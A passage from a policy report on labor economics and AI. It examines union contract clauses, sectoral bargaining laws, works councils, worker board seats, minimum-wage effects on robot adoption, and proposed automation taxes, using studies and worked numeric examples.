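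The share varies widely between unions. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Appendix* gives 17 percent for AFSCME, which represents government workers, 21 percent for AFT, 35 percent for the Communications Workers, 39 percent for the Teamsters and 55 percent for the service workers' union SEIU. Some of these figures come from small samples. The Communications Workers figure is based on 56 members, so the true share could easily be 12 points higher or lower.

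The survey measures what members believe about their contracts, and some answers look odd. Members whose contracts dated from 2021 or earlier were the most likely to report a clause, at 51 percent, compared with 36 percent for contracts from 2024 and 2025. Older contracts may contain broad language on monitoring that newer ones lack, or members may be guessing. A loss of union interest in technology is an unlikely explanation. The questions left out layoffs, staffing and generative AI, so the survey can't show how many workers have protections in those areas.

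*Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), an inventory from the UC Berkeley Labor Center, draws on a review of more than 500 union contracts and includes provisions on workplace technology from over 175 of them, about a third. The contracts aren't a random sample, so the inventory is a better guide to what unions have negotiated than to how often they have done so. Many of the provisions also predate current AI.

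### Whether the clauses have changed anything

The ports offer the best evidence that a contract clause can change which machines employers use. Terminals on both coasts could buy the same cranes and are covered by the same federal labor law, but the ILA's ban has kept fully autonomous cranes out of the East. In the United States, these cranes operate only on the West Coast, where a different union's contract permits them. Scarce land in southern California may have given terminals there an extra reason to automate. The comparison also doesn't show that the ban saved many jobs, since semi-automated cranes spread under the ILA contract.

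Evidence on pay is much weaker. The dockworkers got 62 percent over six years and the actors about 13 percent over four, but a union strong enough to win limits on automation can usually win raises too. The survey has the same problem. Members who reported a monitoring clause scored about three-quarters of a point higher on a five-point scale of influence over technology at work, after adjustment for their union, sector and background. Hertel-Fernandez doesn't claim the clauses caused this, and people who feel involved at work are probably more likely to know what is in their contract. Unions that had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a clause, which also suggests that the leverage came before the clauses.

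Better evidence would come from grievances and arbitration awards, or from hours worked at ports before and after the staffing rule. The actors' rules on synthetics have been in force only since July.

Whether or not clauses on automated monitoring work, most workers don't have one. Unions represented 16.5 million US workers in 2025, or 11.2 percent of employees, according to UCLA IRLE's *State of the Unions 2025* (2026). If 38 percent of them have some protection against automated monitoring, that is about 4 percent of all employees. Hertel-Fernandez also finds that the clauses are not concentrated where monitoring is most common. Workers in retail and manufacturing report above-average monitoring, but union members there are among the least likely to report a clause.

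Layoff bans also leave out people who have not yet been hired, even in unionized workplaces. An employer can hire fewer beginners, the main pattern in the ADP payroll records, without breaking any of these bans.

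## Industry-wide bargaining and worker representation inside firms

A union contract that limits AI binds only the employer that signs it. Competitors can still automate and use the savings to take that employer's customers. Sectoral bargaining, in which unions and employers negotiate terms for a whole industry, would put every competitor under the same limits. Works councils (elected bodies of employees with legal rights over certain company decisions) and employee seats on company boards give workers a say inside a single firm, even one without a union contract.

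### Why a limit at one firm may not last

Suppose two firms each charge $10 to process an insurance claim. Each claim costs $9 to process with human staff and would cost $7 with AI. The first firm's union wins a ban on replacing staff with AI, and the second firm has no union.

| Who uses AI | Price per claim | First firm's profit per claim | Second firm's profit per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10 | $1 | $1 |
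| Only the second firm | $8.50 | −$0.50 | $1.50 |
| Both | $8 | $1 | $1 |

If only the second firm automates, it can cut its price to $8.50 and earn more than before. The first firm must either match that price at a loss or give up customers, and its workers may lose their jobs despite the ban.

If competition leaves each firm its usual $1, as in the last row, employers earn the same whether both automate or neither does, so they have less reason to oppose a limit that binds them all. Customers would pay $2 more per claim under the limit, and if the higher price drove some of them away, some jobs would be lost too.

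A limit on automation lasts longer where rivals can't easily undercut it. The East Coast dockworkers' contract, for example, bars fully autonomous cranes at all the ports it covers, so a terminal in one of those ports can't use them to take cargo from another.

An industry-wide pay floor also raises b in the wage formula, because a worker's alternative employers have to pay it too. The floor reaches people whose workplace has no union, including almost everyone in finance and insurance. The OECD found that bargaining coverage is high and stable only in countries where sectoral bargaining predominates, according to the Center for American Progress' *4 things to know about sectoral bargaining*.

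### How a sectoral agreement would work

Some US unions already bargain with many employers at once. *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* (Sherer and McNicholas, 2026) describes a contract reached in May that covers nearly 30,000 workers at 250 New York hotels. But federal law makes such bargaining voluntary for employers, and the contract doesn't bind hotels that stay out.

The most detailed plan for a compulsory system is the Center for Labor and a Just Economy's *State Sectoral Bargaining Act* (2026), a model law written at Harvard for states to adopt. A union or other worker organization first asks a new state board to recognize an industry or occupation as a sector. Once the organization has the support of 200 workers or 5 percent of the sector, whichever is less, employers must give it workers' contact details and allow up to two paid hours a year for training on workers' rights. With the support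 of 1,000 workers or 25 percent, again whichever is less, it can bargain for everyone in the sector, so 1 percent support would be enough in a sector of 100,000 people.

Several unions can represent the workers together, with votes in proportion to the number of workers each represents. Employers bargain through associations in which no company may hold more than 49 percent of the representation. The state's labor secretary chairs the seven-member state board, and the governor appoints the other six members: three from the general public, two with experience on the workers' side, and one with experience on the employers' side. If no employer representative comes forward, the board can designate one.

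The two sides would have to bargain over technology and job displacement as well as pay. That would settle whether an employer has to discuss the decision to buy AI, which federal law leaves open. The board would also pay for independent technologists to check what either side claims about an AI system. An employer that exaggerated what its software could do, to make its automation option look better, would be more likely to be caught.

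Under the model law described in the Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Model Sectoral Law User Guide & FAQs* (2026), if talks fail, the parties go to mediation and then arbitration, and as a last resort the board sets the terms. A second version of the law lets the board impose terms only after "deliberate, serious, and sustained bad faith bargaining." Under that version, employers could avoid imposed terms by attending every meeting and making reasonable-sounding offers, without ever reaching an agreement. Workers in an industry with few union members would have little chance of forcing a settlement by striking, so the choice between the two versions may matter more than any other detail.

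An agreement takes effect only if a majority of all workers in the sector vote for it. If this means a majority of everyone, not just of those who vote, it will be very hard to achieve. Even among the dues-paying members of the actors' union, only 19 percent voted on its 2026 contract. Once ratified, the terms bind every employer in the sector, though individual workplaces can negotiate better ones.

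The board can also extend the wages and benefits in an existing union contract to every worker in a sector, if the contract covers at least 30 percent of those workers or more of them than any other contract. This route is quicker, but it would not extend the contract's other terms, such as limits on AI.

An agreement among competitors to restrict a technology could also work as a cartel. In the claims example, both firms would gain from a rule that kept out a newcomer offering to process claims for $8 with AI. The model law forbids employer associations to discuss prices and lets the board investigate agreements that exclude rivals. But the board would have to judge whether a rule protects workers or existing firms, and the same rule can protect both.

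Massachusetts is the first real test of industry-wide bargaining. Drivers there for Uber, Lyft and similar companies won a union of 70,000 workers this spring, as *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement* (Block and Sachs, 2026) describes. Block and Sachs run the Harvard center and favor this approach. California and Illinois have passed similar laws. An agreement that the state approves will apply to every company that engages drivers, so a robotaxi company without drivers falls outside it. Sectoral bargaining can stop employers from undercutting each other, but it can't stop a company that has already automated the job from undercutting them.

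### Standards boards and their results

An industry standards board is a public body with worker and employer members that sets or recommends minimum terms for an industry. A governor, legislative leader or labor agency usually appoints the members. The board studies pay and working conditions and recommends standards, and a government agency or the legislature decides whether to adopt them for every employer in the industry. Unlike with a contract, union members don't choose the workers' representatives or vote on the result.

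Deadlock is less of a problem because most boards have public members whose votes can break a tie. California's Industrial Welfare Commission, for example, has two members from labor, two from employers and one from the public. But the boards depend on whoever holds office. California's legislature stopped funding the commission in 2004 because it feared that employers were using the commission to undermine wage and hour laws. The legislature revived it in 2024, and new orders for several industries followed in 2025.

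The boards are best known for their results on pay. A New York board convened in 2015 led to a $15 minimum wage for fast food workers. Sherer and McNicholas consider Minnesota's nursing home board one of the more effective new ones because it can hire its own staff, the state has a clear process for adopting its standards, and it provides for training that helps workers enforce them. They cite California's Fast Food Council as an example of how boards can be less effective without strong support from government leaders.

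California also provides evidence on how a wage floor for one industry affects employment. The legislature, not the council, set the first rate, a $20 minimum wage for fast food chains that took effect in April 2024. Clemens, Edwards and Meer (2025) estimated that fast food employment in the state fell 2.7 percent relative to the rest of the country, a loss of about 18,000 jobs. Sosinskiy and Reich (2024) found higher pay and no loss of jobs. The findings differ even for an ordinary wage increase, whose effects are much easier to study than those of a rule on AI would be.

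Sectoral standards boards have so far concentrated on low-wage work such as fast food and nursing care, so their record is a poor guide to whether they could regulate AI in an insurance office. *Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards*, from PERI, an economics institute at the University of Massachusetts, proposes boards that would oversee technology as well as pay. A board that meets a few times a year and then waits for an agency to act would struggle to write detailed rules for systems that change within months. It could more easily set lasting requirements, such as notice, severance or staffing levels.

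Some of the doubts come from supporters of unions. The Nation's *How Workers Can Achieve Real Power* raises the questions of how a government-led system would work under a hostile administration and how to keep the minimum from becoming the most anyone gets. Workers receive the sectoral terms without joining a union or paying dues. Sherer and McNicholas accept that this can leave unions with fewer members to enforce the terms, and that the gains can disappear quickly if unions lose political strength.

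### Federal law and the 2026 proposals

The main legal obstacle to sectoral bargaining in the United States is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law. The National Labor Relations Act covers most private-sector employees, and courts have long held that states can't regulate conduct the Act protects or prohibits, or interfere with economic pressure that Congress chose to leave unregulated. States can therefore create sectoral bargaining only for people outside the Act, such as farmworkers, domestic workers, public employees and independent contractors. AI can do much more of the work of accountants, claims handlers and software developers, most of whom the Act covers.

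Standards boards avoid the problem because states may set minimum labor standards, as they do with the minimum wage. Employers dispute how far that power extends. MacDonald (2026), a lawyer at Littler Mendelson, which represents employers, argues in *Politics, Preemption, Minimum Labor Standards* that industry councils and similar state laws are eroding the federal system. A board that limited layoffs caused by AI would probably face such a challenge sooner than one that set a wage.

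Some states have tried to prepare for a collapse of federal labor law enforcement. New York and California passed laws in 2025 that let state agencies step in when the National Labor Relations Board fails to act, but federal judges blocked both within months. Washington's 2026 law takes effect only if federal preemption ends or the board gives up jurisdiction, so it is less likely to be blocked in court but has no effect for now.

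Three proposals published this fall would get around the obstacle in different ways. In the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, published on November 12, Patrick Oakford proposes that Congress lift preemption for bargaining with several employers over AI and related technologies. States could then create sectoral bargaining on that subject for workers covered by the federal Act. The rest of federal labor law would stay in place. But employers can easily move office work between states. If Illinois limited AI in claims processing, an insurer could send the claims to a state that didn't.

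*Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, by Aurelia Glass, published by the Center for American Progress in October, argues that a high rate of union membership is sometimes not enough to protect workers when technology changes, and that sectoral bargaining can help. The think tank has also estimated that sectoral bargaining could raise the number of US workers with union-negotiated terms from 16.5 million to 42.4 million, or about 29 percent of employees.

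Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders put more weight on ordinary unions in *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published by the Economic Policy Institute on November 30. They recommend bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which would keep employers out of the union election process and create a procedure for reaching a first contract. That procedure would help workers like those at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, who are still waiting for a first contract. The bill would also let unions strike or boycott one company to put pressure on another, which would make it easier to organize an industry. It would not settle whether an employer must bargain over buying AI. The House passed the bill in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never did.

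Lynn Rhinehart, a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, argued in September against any loosening of preemption. Preemption stops some states from helping unions, but loosening it would also let other states weaken them, and Republicans control the governorship and legislature in more states than Democrats do. Rhinehart also points out that the governors of Virginia, Colorado and California have vetoed pro-union bills within the past year.

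This objection is strongest against a general repeal of preemption. Congress could write Oakford's narrower exception so that states may only add bargaining rights over AI, not remove them, though it would have to reject amendments that weakened this limit. Rhinehart would rather change federal rules to require the labor board to grant workers' requests to bargain with several employers together unless the employers show that it is impossible. That change would apply in every state, but like the PRO Act, it would have to pass Congress.

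### Works councils and technology agreements

German employees can elect a works council in any private workplace with at least five permanent staff. The council's power comes from a list of decisions that management can't make without it. The council can't call a strike, and it generally can't negotiate wages that a union contract normally sets.

In Germany, an employer needs the works council's consent to introduce technology that monitors employees' behavior or performance. Courts have applied this to any system that could be used for monitoring, even if the employer has no such plan. The rule can therefore cover most workplace software, which records who did what and when. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. In the US, by contrast, an employer can impose its last offer after a deadlock.

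A 2021 reform added rights specific to AI. Employers must inform the council about planned uses of AI. When the council has to assess an AI system, the law treats hiring an outside expert as necessary, so the council no longer has to prove it needs one. The employer pays, but the two sides must still agree on the expert and the cost.

These rights are much weaker when AI replaces workers. If a company with more than 20 employees plans a major restructuring, the council can't veto it but can force the company to negotiate a social plan, which usually includes severance. The social plan lowers v, much as severance clauses in US contracts do, while the monitoring right protects workers' rents.

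Employers can also avoid the monitoring right. In January 2024, a Hamburg labor court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the company couldn't see what they typed. Councils also help only where workers elect them. They represent roughly four in ten private-sector employees in Germany, and small firms seldom have one.

The Nordic countries rely more on agreements between unions and employers. In 1975, Norway's main union and employer federations signed an agreement on computer systems. It required employers to inform workers' representatives before introducing a system and let workers elect their own specialists on the subject. Sweden's 1976 codetermination law requires an employer with a union contract to negotiate before any important change. After local and then national talks, however, the employer can usually go ahead without the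 union's consent, so these rights mainly give workers information and time.

In Britain, the TUC's *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (2026) similarly calls for a legal right to shape high-impact AI at work. The think tank IPPR wants employers to disclose their AI use and consult staff about it, or even negotiate. The United States would need to change federal law to allow works councils, which are generally banned because employers may not support or dominate a labor organization. Congress wrote that ban to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled.

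### What board seats do to wages

German companies with more than 500 employees generally have to give employee representatives a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Above 2,000 employees the share is half, but the chair, whom shareholders can choose, has a tie-breaking vote. Shareholders can therefore outvote employees in both cases.

Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, used a change in the law to measure the effects of giving workers board seats. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations had to reserve a third of their board for workers. The reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but older ones had to keep the seats. The researchers compared firms incorporated shortly before and shortly after the change. To check for other causes of any differences, they made the same comparison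 for limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect.

Board seats had no effect on wages, even at firms where pay was especially flexible. They also didn't change how much of a firm's gains went into pay, which is the nearest equivalent to β. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining report no larger effect in industries where few workers have industry-wide contracts and pay varies widely, which suggests that board seats didn't fail to raise wages simply because such contracts had already settled them. They also report no larger effect where works councils are more common.

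The study also tested whether workers on boards drive away investment by demanding a share of its returns. The NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020) reports that firms with worker directors had 40 to 50 percent larger long-term capital stocks. In the published version, Jäger and colleagues say only that capital rose "if anything," which is a safer reading. More capital per worker isn't necessarily good for workers, since it can include machines that replace them.

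Two other studies also found little or no effect on pay. In 1991, Finland gave employees of firms with at least 150 staff a right to representation in company decision-making. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021) found that this right had at most small positive effects on wages, job security and health, and slightly raised productivity. In Norway, Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) found that workers earn more at firms with employee directors, but that the difference disappears after accounting for firm size and unionization. Minority board seats therefore look like an unpromising way to raise pay. The laws in these studies gave workers a voice but no majority or right to strike over the outcome, so the results don't rule out an effect from stronger rights.

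### What representation does to technology

The effect on how firms use technology is less certain, because researchers have no reform as clean as Germany's with which to isolate it. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) compared German workplaces in a 2016 survey and found that those with works councils had less digital technology on average. Among workplaces where many people did physically demanding jobs, however, those with councils had more. This suggests that councils are more receptive to technology that reduces physical strain. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) found that in 28 European countries, workplaces with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and data analytics.

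These are comparisons between workplaces, and workers may be more likely to elect a council where they already expect trouble from new technology. The comparisons give little support to the claim that representation generally blocks adoption. But a council can delay a particular system, since management has to wait for its consent or for a ruling. Whether the delay helps or hurts depends on how good the system is, as Ford's experience with automated quality checks suggests.

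The TUC argues that Nordic workers accept AI more readily because they have more power over it, and quotes a Stockholm trade unionist: "We don't fear new technology, we fear old technology." Eurostat figures are consistent with readier acceptance. In 2025, 42 percent of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI, the highest share in the European Union, where the average was 20 percent. The figures show that strong unions and rapid adoption can coexist, but not that worker power made the difference, because Nordic firms were also early users of most digital technology and their governments pay generously for retraining.

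One would expect rights like Germany's to matter most for monitoring. In the OECD's survey, managers in Germany and the other three European countries were far less likely than US managers to report that their firms used software to evaluate performance. This fits the expectation, though differences in management culture could explain some of the gap.

The evidence on AI specifically comes mainly from case studies. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* uses the example of Deutsche Telekom to argue that stronger worker rights encourage employers to use AI to complement skills instead of replacing them. Deutsche Telekom is a former state monopoly with a strong union and works council, so the same rights might not have the same effect at a smaller company.

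Protecting current staff can also make it harder for other people to find work. In *German Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2017) studied the spread of industrial robots in Germany between 1994 and 2014. Workers in the most exposed industries were more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different role. The loss of factory jobs came almost entirely from firms creating fewer positions for young people. Works councils are only one possible cause, but the pattern is what one would expect from a body that existing employees elect. Hiring of young Americans has similarly fallen in jobs exposed to AI, and the German pattern suggests that German-style representation would do little to reverse that fall. A sectoral agreement could set a minimum number of trainee positions for every employer, if the unions were willing to give up some of their members' pay in exchange.

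## Employers' incentives to automate and proposals to change them

A common objection to strengthening workers' bargaining power is that employers will replace them sooner, because strong contracts and industry-wide pay floors make labor more expensive relative to machines. In the earlier example, a $24 machine was worth buying to replace a worker on a union wage of $27, but not one on the market wage of $20. The strength of this objection depends on how much employers respond to higher wages, and on whether workers can bargain over automation as well as pay.

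### Minimum wages and robots

Economists have studied how higher wages affect automation mostly through minimum wage increases, because these raise pay at many firms at a time the firms didn't choose. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026, *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*) linked Census records on US manufacturers to data on robot imports from 1992 to 2021. Their sample covered about 240,000 single-site firms, according to Lichtenberg (2026, *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*). The researchers counted a firm as adopting robots when it began importing them from Japan, Germany or Switzerland.

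States with high minimum wages differ from other states in many ways, so the preferred test compares firms in neighboring counties on either side of a state border, which share a local economy but have different minimum wages. A 10 percent higher minimum wage was associated with an 8.4 percent higher likelihood of adopting robots, and other methods gave similar results. The increase is relative to the average adoption rate, so if 20 firms in 1,000 would otherwise have bought robots, about 22 would do so with a 10 percent higher minimum wage.

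Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure what happened to the workers. Their sample also leaves out companies with several plants, and import records don't include robots bought from a domestic dealer. In NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution*, Robert Seamans, one of the researchers, says the results do "not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful" and recommends retraining and other help for workers.

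The evidence from Germany, which introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, is weaker. Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier (2023), in *Robot Adoption at German Plants*, followed factories that had no robots in 2014. Those that raised pay because of the new law were 3 percentage points more likely to adopt robots by 2018 than similar factories that didn't. That is a large difference, since the share of all German factories with robots rose by only about 3 points in those years. But the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and with fewer control variables it falls to 1.6 points and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers found no effect outside manufacturing. They call the result "suggestive" because factories that paid low wages may have differed in other ways.

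*The German minimum wage*, which uses the same survey of employers, found that the law raised personnel costs but had no effect on investment or productivity. This is compatible with a rise in robot purchases. Only 1.6 percent of German workplaces used robots in 2018, so such a rise could easily be too small to change average investment.

The effect on jobs also looks small. *Long-term employment effects of the minimum wage in Germany* (2024) puts the loss at 0.5 percent of total employment and 2.4 percent of marginal employment (jobs with very low earnings). Deng, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age*, studied German factories that adopted robots for any reason and found no fall in employment for any occupation or age group, though turnover among low-skilled workers rose sharply.

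Higher wages may have a larger effect on which machines companies invent. *Induced Automation* (2022) used patents to estimate that a 1 percent rise in low-skill wages leads to 2 to 5 percent more automation innovation. The effect also seems to work in reverse. After Germany's Hartz reforms of the early 2000s, which cut support for the long-term unemployed and loosened rules on low-paid work, foreign firms that sold more to Germany produced fewer automation inventions than other foreign firms. Higher pay for skilled workers can hold back automation, according to *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, a University of Zurich research summary.

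The objection is therefore partly right, at least for factory work. For AI, the strength of the objection depends on how close the machine's cost is to the wage. If AI can do an hour's work for $24, a raise from $23 to $25 could lead the employer to replace the worker. If AI can do it for $5, the employer will automate at either wage, and a worker who accepts lower pay would keep the job only a little longer. Where AI can't do the work at all, the raise carries no such risk.

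### Bargaining over wages alone, or over wages and machines

Minimum wages and many union contracts set pay but leave the choice of technology to the employer. Suppose an insurer has three departments. Workers in each could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, but the cost of having a machine do an hour of their work differs by department. The table compares a union that wins $27 an hour and leaves machinery to the employer with one that bargains over both wages and machinery.

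| Department | Machine's cost per hour | Bargaining over wages only | Bargaining over wages and machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | $16 | machine | machine |
| Claims | $24 | machine | worker at $24.50 |
| Complaints | $30 | worker at $27 | worker at $24.50 |
| Employer's cost for one hour in each | | $67 | $65 |
| Workers' total gain over $20 | | $7 | $9 |

In claims, a machine that costs $24 an hour replaces workers who could earn $20 an hour in other jobs, which wastes $4 an hour. Bargaining over both wages and automation avoids this waste, and the two sides split the $4. They still automate billing, because the machine there costs less than the workers could earn in other jobs. Economists call this efficient bargaining, and it is the main reply to the argument that workers with more bargaining power necessarily lose their jobs faster.

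Such a deal can fail for several reasons. The complaints staff might vote against it because they would give up $2.50 an hour to save their colleagues' jobs. The billing staff would lose their jobs either way, so the union would have to win them severance. If the cost of the claims machine drops to $18 next year, the employer will regret the promise. A contract could allow for this by letting the employer automate later in return for an agreed payment.

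Some managers may not want a deal. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) point out in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that managers who have hostile relations with a union may automate to strengthen their bargaining position and perhaps eventually get rid of the union. Such managers would reject even an offer that saved them money this year. US law makes refusal easier because it is unclear whether an employer must bargain over buying AI.

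German evidence gives some support to the idea that a say over technology protects jobs. *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (2025) combined records of individual workers with data on robot purchases and found that workers already employed at a plant were less likely to leave or lose their jobs during automation if the plant had a works council. However, works councils generally don't negotiate pay, so the study doesn't test the effect of bargaining over pay and technology together.

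### The AI Layoff Trap

A deal that suits a firm and its workers can still harm other firms. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas model an industry in which workers are also customers. A firm that automates keeps all the savings, but other firms lose most of the sales when its former workers spend less.

Their illustrative figures can be scaled to a worker who costs $100 a day. AI does the same work for $30, so automating the position saves $70. The displaced worker replaces $30 of the lost pay through a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 a day in sales. Converting a position to AI costs from almost nothing to $100 a day, depending on how difficult it is.

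A firm with no competitors bears the whole $35 of lost spending, so it automates only the positions that cost less than $70 − $35 = $35 to convert, which is 35 percent of them. With ten equal firms, each bears $3.50 and automates the positions that cost less than $66.50 to convert. In general, the share automated is (s − ℓ/N)/k, where s is the saving per position, ℓ the lost spending, N the number of firms and k the cost of converting the most expensive position. Firms acting together would choose (s − ℓ)/k. The table shows daily amounts, averaged over all positions.

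| Number of firms | Positions automated | Owners' gain from AI | Workers' income (was $100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.13 | $76 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.59 | $63 |
| 10 | 66.5% | $1.16 | $53 |
| 100 | 69.7% | $0.12 | $51 |

With 100 firms, competition leads owners to automate twice as much as would be best for them, and they gain almost nothing from it. They do this even if they know the result, because a firm that holds back gives up its own savings and is still hurt by its rivals' layoffs. If conversion is free and automation saves less than the industry loses in sales, every firm automates everything, and all of them end up worse off than if none had automated.

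Workers at one firm can't solve the problem by bargaining with their employer. Suppose they win severance worth $20 a day for each automated position. The firm's saving falls to $50, and because displaced workers spend half of the $20 in the industry, the industry's lost sales fall to $25. With ten firms, the share of positions automated drops from 66.5 to 47.5 percent. But each firm still ignores nine-tenths of the $25, which falls on the owners of its rivals. Those owners aren't part of the negotiations, and the rivals' remaining workers have no reason to negotiate because, in the model, they lose nothing.

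An agreement among firms comes closer to solving the problem, but a partial one isn't enough. If five of the ten firms act together, they take half of the lost sales into account and automate 52.5 percent of their positions. An agreement covering all ten would solve the problem, but each member would gain by breaking it. Firms can't easily check how much their rivals have automated, and by the time they found out, the cheating firm would have made investments that are hard to reverse.

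Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that collective bargaining fails for the same reason. That holds for voluntary agreements, but a sectoral agreement under a law like the Harvard model binds every employer in the sector. A state board could also demand the records that rivals can't see, and set severance or limits on automation for the whole industry. These rules would still not reach foreign competitors or companies that never had workers in those jobs.

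### Which taxes would correct it

*The AI Layoff Trap* proposes a tax on each automated position equal to the lost sales that fall on other firms. With ten firms, each automated position causes $35 a day in lost sales, of which the automating firm bears $3.50, so the tax is $31.50. Because each firm then faces the full $35, it automates 35 percent of positions, as firms acting together would. As the number of firms grows, the tax approaches $35. Spending the revenue on retraining would reduce the lost sales, so the tax could shrink over time.

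A tax on profits wouldn't change a firm's incentive to automate. If the government takes a quarter of all profits, the level of automation that was most profitable before the tax is still the most profitable after it. A basic income paid to everyone also leaves the incentive unchanged, because a firm's customers receive it whether or not the firm automates.

An automation tax would also change bargaining power, though the model doesn't capture this because it holds pay fixed. Like severance, the tax makes the option to automate less valuable to the employer, so it could raise wages even if the employer never automated.

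The case for a tax this large depends heavily on the assumption that displaced workers don't fully replace their lost income. If they did, firms would automate the right amount. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and a subsidy would be the right policy. The assumption is reasonable because past layoffs have usually caused lasting income losses.

The assumption that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products matters less. If they spent half, as workers do with their pay, ten firms would automate about 64 percent of positions instead of 66.5, because each would still take account of less than a fifth of the lost sales. The best level for the owners as a group would stay at 35 percent. The model also has only one industry and one period, with no investment and no central bank to cut interest rates when spending falls. Falk and Tsoukalas argue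 that adding industries would make the problem worse, because layoffs in one reduce spending in the others. But money that leaves one industry can become income in another, such as data center construction.

The model also measures losses in dollars. In its basic version, the industry sells the same amount after automation at a lower price, so customers gain some of what owners lose. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates these gains when AI raises output.

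They say that testing the theory would require far more displacement than has happened so far. Evidence for it would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support. A country that introduced the tax alone might push automation abroad, so they suggest coordination between countries or a charge on imports.

### How taxes treat workers and machines now

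A more modest argument is that the tax system favors machines over workers and should stop. In the United States, an employer pays a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages, and the worker pays the same rate plus income tax. The employer pays no payroll tax on an AI subscription. If a worker earns $30 an hour, the employer pays $32.30, so an AI service that does the same work for $31 an hour saves the employer money even though it costs more than the worker's pay.

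Equipment has a further advantage because companies can deduct its full cost in the year they buy it. If a $1,000 machine brings in $1,100 a year later, then at the 21 percent corporate rate the deduction saves $210 and the tax on the proceeds is $231. The company puts in $790 and gets back $869, a 10 percent return, the same as if there were no tax. Companies can deduct wages too, but workers still owe payroll and income tax on them.

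Acemoglu and colleagues propose taxing the hiring and training of people at the same rate as the purchase of equipment and software. If a worker's wage is $30 and a competing AI service costs $31, the government could do this by dropping the employer's payroll tax or by charging the same rate on AI services. Either change would make the worker cheaper, but neither would if the service cost $10. Equal treatment therefore affects only decisions where the two costs are close, and falling AI prices will probably make those less common.

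The effect of a payroll tax cut on automation also depends on how much of the cut goes to workers. If wages rise by the full amount, labor costs the employer as much as before and the incentive to automate doesn't change. Workers with little bargaining power would capture less of the cut, so the incentive to automate their jobs would fall the most.

An automation tax goes further than equal treatment, and a flat one can block useful automation. Suppose the government charges $8 for each hour of work that a machine takes over. The tax raises the cost of the wasteful $24 machine to $32, so it no longer replaces the $27 worker. But it also raises the cost of a $16 machine to $24, which stops that machine from replacing a worker who earns the market wage of $20, and society loses $4 an hour. Charging more where workers earn larger rents would avoid this, but the government would need to know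 each worker's next-best wage.

### What counts as automation

Any such tax needs a definition of automation, and most AI tools are hard to classify. A program that drafts reports for engineers saves time, which may let the company employ fewer engineers but may also let those who stay take on harder work. Programs built on similar technology can also serve opposite purposes. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an assistant that guides custodial workers through their tasks with the app Amazon uses to manage its delivery drivers. They suspect the main difference is intention, since the assistant is meant to give workers more autonomy and the app is meant to control them.

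Each practical way of measuring automation to tax it has a flaw. A tax on industrial robots is easy to collect but misses software. A tax on AI spending treats a tool that teaches an apprentice the same as one that replaces the apprentice. Companies can easily avoid a tax on job cuts by not replacing people who leave, and the tax can also penalize a company that is shrinking because it lost customers. A new company that never employed people to do the work would owe little under any of these taxes except the one on AI spending.

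Falk and Tsoukalas expect procurement records, payroll data and audits to allow approximate measurement, and argue that a rough tax is still useful. In their model, the loss grows with the square of the excess automation, so a tax of half the right size cuts the excess in half and removes three-quarters of the loss. This argument works well when the right rate is uncertain, but poorly when it is unclear what to tax, because setting the rate correctly won't fix a tax that falls on tools that help workers.

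### Building pro-worker AI

Governments could also try to influence which AI systems companies build. In a February 2026 proposal published by the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five kinds and illustrate most of them with examples from electrical work.

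| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor's share of income | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | may rise or fall | about the same | unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | a faster electric cable stripper | may rise or fall | about the same | unclear |
| Automating | robot that installs cable | falls | falls | no |
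| Expertise-leveling | device that lets a technician measure blood oxygen | rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | unclear | unclear |
| Task-creating | fiber-optic networks that need new skills to install | rises | rises | yes |

A tool that speeds up work may not raise pay, because if electricians can install cable twice as fast, the price of installation may fall by more than half. Task-creating technology is arguably the only kind that is clearly good for workers, because it creates demand for skills that few people have yet. By one estimate, more than six in ten US workers in 2018 had jobs in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new work doesn't always go to the people who need it. Much of the new work after 1980 was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, while automation mostly removed factory and office jobs.

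Three hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics show how a tool's design can affect workers. The first guides an untrained person step by step, so the airline no longer needs to pay for a mechanic's training. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but it also lets beginners compete with experienced colleagues. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no workers to compete with.

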